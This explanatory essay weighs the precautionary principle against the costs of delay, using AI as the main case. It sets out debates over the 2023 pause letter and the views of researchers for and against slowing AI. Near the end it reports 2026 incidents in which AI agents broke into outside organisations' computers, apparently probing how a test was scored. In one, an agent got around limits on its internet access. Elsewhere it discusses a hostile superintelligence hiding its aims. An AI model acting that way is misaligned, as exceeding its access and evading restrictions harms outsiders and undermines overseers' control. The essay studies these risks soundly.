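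In the model, a technology is either good or dangerous, and once a firm has expanded it, nobody can shrink it again. A regulator wants to protect society from a firm that is too eager to expand the technology because it ignores some of the harm to others or keeps an unusually large share of the gains. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know exactly how the firm learns or how eager it is.

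Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible worst-case outcome. The limit caps how far the firm may expand the technology in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing for staying within the cap. For example, a firm might be allowed ten sites in the first year, and fifty in the second if trials at the first ten had gone well.

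The regulator sets the cap at how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows. If the firm knows nothing more, the regulator can't improve on that path. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, it probably has a reason, such as a worrying test result. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, anything that makes the firm hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too.

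Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and is one the regulator would still want to follow later. This partly addresses the fear that a temporary restraint will become permanent, as with the American mobile telephone delay. But the proof assumes a regulator who cares only about society's welfare, and real regulators also worry about blame.

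The assumption that the firm is over-eager matters even more. Many inventions in the historical argument benefited people who never paid the inventor, so private firms may have adopted them too slowly, and a cap on speed can't correct that. The model also has a single firm and no rival countries, although gunpowder shows how much a restraint can depend on what rivals do. Even under the theorem, the best cap may be so high that the firm never reaches it, if the regulator thinks danger is unlikely and the benefits are large.

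Slowing a technology can also give people time to make it safer, for instance by writing laws or developing a vaccine. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when a dangerous technology can become safe over time but is less likely to do so once it is widely used.

### The dangers that delay leaves in place

Critics of delay reply that the world without a new technology is dangerous too. A technology that might cause a global disaster might also help prevent one, for example by helping people detect a new disease or deflect an asteroid. In the break-even example, suppose the technology would have cut the yearly chance of some other catastrophe of the same size by 0.1 percentage points. Ten years of delay then adds about 1 point of risk, so to break even the delay must cut the technology's own risk by about 2.25 points instead of 1.25.

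This reply is sound in principle, but its strength depends on the danger. An asteroid big enough to end humanity arrives so rarely that delaying defences by ten years adds almost no risk. A severe pandemic is much more likely, so delaying vaccines could add far more.

Taleb and colleagues answer this kind of argument by comparing the promotion of modified crops as a remedy for famine to urging people "to play Russian roulette in order to get out of poverty". The comparison assumes that the crops carry a real chance of ruin, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that people can safely leave the existing danger alone or deal with it by simpler means. That may be true of vitamin A deficiency in a country with a good supplement programme, but it is not true in every village.

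Wildavsky and others also argued that wealth and knowledge protect people from dangers nobody has foreseen. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month a far stronger one, of magnitude 8.8, killed about 500 in Chile, which was richer and had much better buildings. The epicentres were at different distances from large cities, but wealth and good building codes clearly saved many lives.

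However, Chileans had written those codes after earlier earthquakes, so the example also relies on surviving one's mistakes. Wealth and general knowledge can help against a new disease that spreads over months, but they can do little against a failure that destroys everything at once. Growth may still help people avoid such a failure, since richer societies can spend more on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, argues that faster growth can lower the total risk by making people willing to pay for safety sooner. That works only if they do pay and safety research keeps up with the dangers.

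### Fears that fit anything

A more basic objection is that anyone can claim a tiny chance of ruin from almost anything. Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* describes the world as a small explored garden surrounded by a dark forest of possible disasters, including plagues, wars, volcanoes and new ice ages. Nobody can spend without limit to prevent them all, so people still have to weigh costs and probabilities. The article adds that a drastic remedy can make a disaster worse, though its example, that ending coal use might raise sea levels by reducing snowfall over Greenland, is itself a speculative fear.

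The objection is particularly damaging to Taleb and colleagues' claim that ruin is infinitely bad. They reason that any chance above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every possible benefit. But if refusing a technology also leaves some chance of ruin, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. The sensible fix is to compare the chance of ruin under each choice, but that requires estimating probabilities, which Taleb and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

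They do try to limit what counts as a threat. They say they would not invoke the principle over the Loch Ness monster even if it existed, because it could hurt people only in Loch Ness. Scratching one's nose doesn't qualify either, since living things have made countless small movements without ending life on Earth. These limits exclude the most absurd cases, but any new thing that could spread worldwide can still count as a threat, however weak the reason to think it harmful.

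The same problem affects arguments that rely on a risk being above zero. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases a legal duty to regulate artificial intelligence partly on general agreement that its risk of causing extinction is "non-zero". Almost any new technology could meet that test. The paper also cites surveys of researchers who put the risk much higher, which is a better reason for concern if their estimates are reliable.

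Teller's fear deserved attention both because the outcome would have been terrible and because he could say, step by step, how it would happen, so other physicists could check each step. The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 also described a mechanism that others could test. A vaguer fear may still prove correct, as Crutzen's bromine example suggests, but people have less reason to think they would learn anything from a delay.

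In *The precautionary principle under fire*, Read and O'Riordan regard twenty years of experience with modified crops as no time on an ecological scale. They want long, independent studies, but find it hard to see how anyone could do them safely with present technology. On those terms, no evidence that people could now collect would justify lifting the restraint. Under an adaptive speed limit, a regulator could start with a few isolated fields and allow more as results came in, but only if the first fields were truly isolated.

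## How the comparison is used in the dispute over slowing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter on artificial intelligence. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed the letter, but no major laboratory stopped.

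For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper was coursework without peer review. Almost none of the respondents had expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

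One anonymous signatory applied the counterfactual to industrialisation. The signatory would not have given up the industrial revolution's benefits, but thought people should have understood and dealt with its environmental and economic effects better over the next hundred years. This scenario changes much less of history than a ban on steam would. It is plausible for visible harms, such as smoke and dangerous mills, where earlier study might have led to earlier rules. It is less plausible for the climate, since even Arrhenius, who calculated the warming, expected it to be welcome.

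Another signatory struggled to think of any time when a six-month pause would not have improved how people adopted technology. Penicillin in 1944 is an obvious counterexample, and so is the American delay in introducing mobile telephones.

### Failed prophecies and jet aircraft

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Ronald Bailey (2023), the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, answers the letter with a list of failed predictions. He recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution forecast that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct by 2000. Bailey concludes that people are terrible at foreseeing disasters, and that the letter demanded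 nearly perfect foresight.

His list has the same flaw as a list of successful inventions, because he chose the predictions knowing that they had failed. Henderson was right about lead, and the chemists who warned about CFCs were right about ozone. The signatories also asked for confidence, which is a lower standard than near-perfect foresight. If people can't foresee disasters, their predictions of safety are unreliable too.

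Bailey's better argument is one that Wildavsky made. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wanted to release less powerful versions first and learn from them, to avoid facing a problem with only one chance to solve it. Bailey also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who sees little point in designing controls for failures that nobody yet understands. This approach works if the failures of weaker systems show how stronger ones will fail.

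Gizmodo reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In the Today in the Markets account, he compared it to regulating them in 1925. LeCun thought the debate on existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he also rejected the idea that people would switch on a superintelligent system untested, comparing this to building the first transatlantic jet and immediately sending a thousand people across the ocean in it.

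Aviation does show how trial and error can work. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until the fuselage burst, and traced the failures to metal fatigue. Other manufacturers learned from the result.

But 1925 is an awkward date for LeCun's argument, because the next year the United States passed a law under which officials licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Those officials couldn't have written rules for jet engines, but they didn't need to, and the agencies that grew out of such laws already existed when jets arrived. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe.

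### Electricity, encryption and uranium

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, summarises their essay *AI as Normal Technology* as a challenge to the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. They distinguish three stages: invention, such as a new language model; innovation, which turns the invention into a useful product; and diffusion, in which people widely adopt the product. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they place most recent advances in generative AI in the invention stage. In his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". That pace would give people time to notice and correct problems, as they did with road crashes.

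The slow spread of tractors supports this. However, a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and defend their position on misuse with different historical cases.

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it to hide messages. It also proposed that every product include a way for officials to read private communications, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is a good example for critics of precaution because the restrictions would have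 taken protection away from everyone else, even though the danger was real and criminals do use encryption.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite nuclear weapons as an example of a restraint that partly worked. It required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it relied on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They would rather strengthen what an attacker might target. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or pay people to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids. They write that when computer worms began to spread, people improved browsers and operating systems rather than restricting the internet.

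They add that the American government has so far done little of this. They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. So the disagreement is partly about how much a few extra months would help.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, since the engine also spread gradually and one of its harms was still global.

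Researchers who favour international controls also use the nuclear comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can also help identify policies that would fail for AI. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. In one account she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve America's lead. A proposal to slow AI that froze one country's advantage could fail for the same reason.

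### What a failure can teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), agree that engineers learn from failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes NASA's response to the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and see how the cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

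Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't do this. Engineers train a modern AI system on data rather than designing it part by part, and nobody can fully explain why it behaves as it does. When it misbehaves, the company trains it further until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the industry to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison.

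They also doubt that a small disaster would warn people about a large one. They argue that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any early disaster would come from a weaker system. People could then blame the criminal who used it, or conclude that the system needed to be cleverer. They cite Covid-19 as a wasted warning. In their view, the mere possibility that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic should have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, but most did not.

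Their point about diagnosis is well supported. The claim that the decisive failure would come without a useful warning is much more speculative, because it assumes that a dangerous system would be hostile and competent enough to hide its hostility. Physicists checked Teller's fear by calculation, but nobody can yet do that for this one, so it is harder to confirm or dismiss.

### Harm that builds up

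The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative ones, which lead to catastrophe more slowly. In an accumulative catastrophe, people build AI into politics, the economy and the armed forces, and each system gradually becomes more fragile. Eventually, a shock that these systems could once have absorbed makes them collapse together.

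In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the banking system to show why accidents might give no useful warning until late. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For most of that time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Regulators now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks people need something similar for AI. The damage from lead built up unnoticed in a similar way, though without the sudden collapse.

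She also finds a problem for the precautionary principle. Suppose a government forbids any step that carries more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and companies release twenty systems that each carry a 0.5 per cent chance. No single release breaks the rule, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent:

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge AI releases separately or together. A government that judges twenty releases one at a time may approve every one. The same would have been true of cars, since no single car noticeably warms the planet.

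The participants are therefore relying on different kinds of past technology:

| View | Reach of the worst harm | Time to respond | Do early failures teach enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Bailey | Limited enough to learn from | Years of testing | Yes |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Many separate attacks and accidents | Decades for economic effects, far less for attacks | Mostly, if governments strengthen defences |
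| Kasirzadeh | Global | Years of gradual weakening, then a sudden crisis | Perhaps only when it is late |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone | Almost none at the end | Probably not |

AI has caused no global disaster so far, which supports the first two rows. But the systems in the last row don't exist yet, and the kind of fragility Kasirzadeh describes would be hard to see before a crisis. AI probably carries several of these risks at once, as the engine did, so calling its harms simply local or global would be misleading.

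### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents and described the break-in in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

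These incidents weaken one of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restricting AI companies, that the burden falls on firms not directly responsible for the harm. Here the companies' own systems did the damage. The incidents also make it hard to say that AI's harms are still unknown. But like the refinery deaths of 1924, they settle only part of the question. The break-ins proved that agents can attack outsiders without authorization, but not that a later system could cause a global catastrophe.

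OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as announced in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. These pauses were a stronger response than Yudkowsky and Soares had described in 2025, when they complained that people shrugged off warning signs. However, the September incident came after the first round of pauses, so the companies had not yet fixed the problem.

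In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did, though, sign a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies.

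The companies are in much the same position as the two rival states in the gunpowder example. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies didn't trust one another to keep to it. Outside evaluators could help by telling each company what the others are doing, but a company that refuses to take part can still gain from the others' restraint.

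There seems to be no reliable estimate yet of the losses from the 2026 pauses. The loss is the delay to better models. Company revenue would be a poor measure of it, since customers could go on using existing models. On the invented figures from the earlier break-even example, even a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe, anything above about 1 in 20,000, would justify a two-week delay. But a pause could raise the risk instead if the company loses its lead to a less careful rival.

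### Was the 2023 letter premature?

Koh and Sanguanmoo, who proved the result about adaptive speed limits, think it was. In the version of their paper dated 2 June 2026, the month before the break-in at Hugging Face, they write that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

The incidents do not by themselves prove the signatories right. A six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before 2026, and it might only have delayed the same incidents until early 2027. To prevent them, the laboratories would have had to develop in those six months controls that they still lacked three years later. Much of what people now know about how agents misbehave also comes from building more capable agents, so waiting in 2023 might have taught them little.

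With the same invented figures, though, a six-month pause would have been worthwhile if it had cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 1,600. If the pause had also delayed all of AI's later benefits by six months, and those benefits would eventually have been worth half a year's welfare every year, the required cut would have been about 1 in 160. Whether the letter could have achieved that is a matter of judgement. The signatories could name subjects to study, but they had no test that a laboratory could pass to resume work, and no way to stop a laboratory that refused to pause. The biologists of 1974 were better placed, because they asked for a halt to particular experiments and almost everyone who did that work knew and trusted them.

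Koh and Sanguanmoo are probably right that the letter came too early for the pause it requested, but it may still have been useful as a warning. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor who signed it, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious, though he admitted that nobody could know whether they had slowed down.

The novelist Samuel Butler gave an earlier warning in 1872, four years before Otto's engine. In a passage that Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, he feared how quickly machines were changing and wanted that change checked "while we can still check it". He then argued for destroying the more advanced machines. Anyone who had followed his advice would have lost the engine and everything built on it. But Collingridge later developed his concern about timing, which also applies to AI.

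The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but they may be unprepared for the harm if they wait for firm evidence. This dilemma differs from Collingridge's version in its speed. In late 1925, the committee on leaded petrol could study the same fuel that drivers had bought in 1923, whereas a company may have replaced an AI system by the time a careful study of it appears.

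### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom, whose work did much to spread the fear of existential risk, has recently argued for haste. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

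His argument depends on superintelligence being able to extend healthy life enormously. Suppose it could, so that the years before it hardly count by comparison. Suppose too that each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying in any year, and that launching it today carries a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. (These numbers are made up.) A person's chance of reaching the long life is then:

Chance of surviving the wait × (1 − risk at launch)

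Launching today gives people an 80 per cent chance of survival. If the launch is delayed ten years, they have about a 90 per cent chance of being alive when it happens, so its risk must fall from 20 to about 11.5 per cent to keep their overall chance of survival the same. That is a cut of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 1.25 in the earlier example, where people lost some welfare by waiting but not their lives.

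Bostrom concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. He also accepts that if other medical advances could keep people alive much longer, the best launch date might move back by decades, because fewer people would die during the wait.

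Supporters of Golden Rice made a similar complaint, that opponents ignored the people who would die without it, but they could measure the vitamin A in the rice. Some supporters of AI hope that a superintelligence would cure ageing, much as the alchemists who discovered gunpowder were looking for eternal life. Nobody has shown that it would, and people can use a promise that large to justify almost any risk.

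The calculation also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he explains that he left out an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that a full judgement would have to consider other factors. If later generations were counted, a much smaller cut in risk would again be enough to justify waiting. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he might benefit from an early cure for ageing, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.
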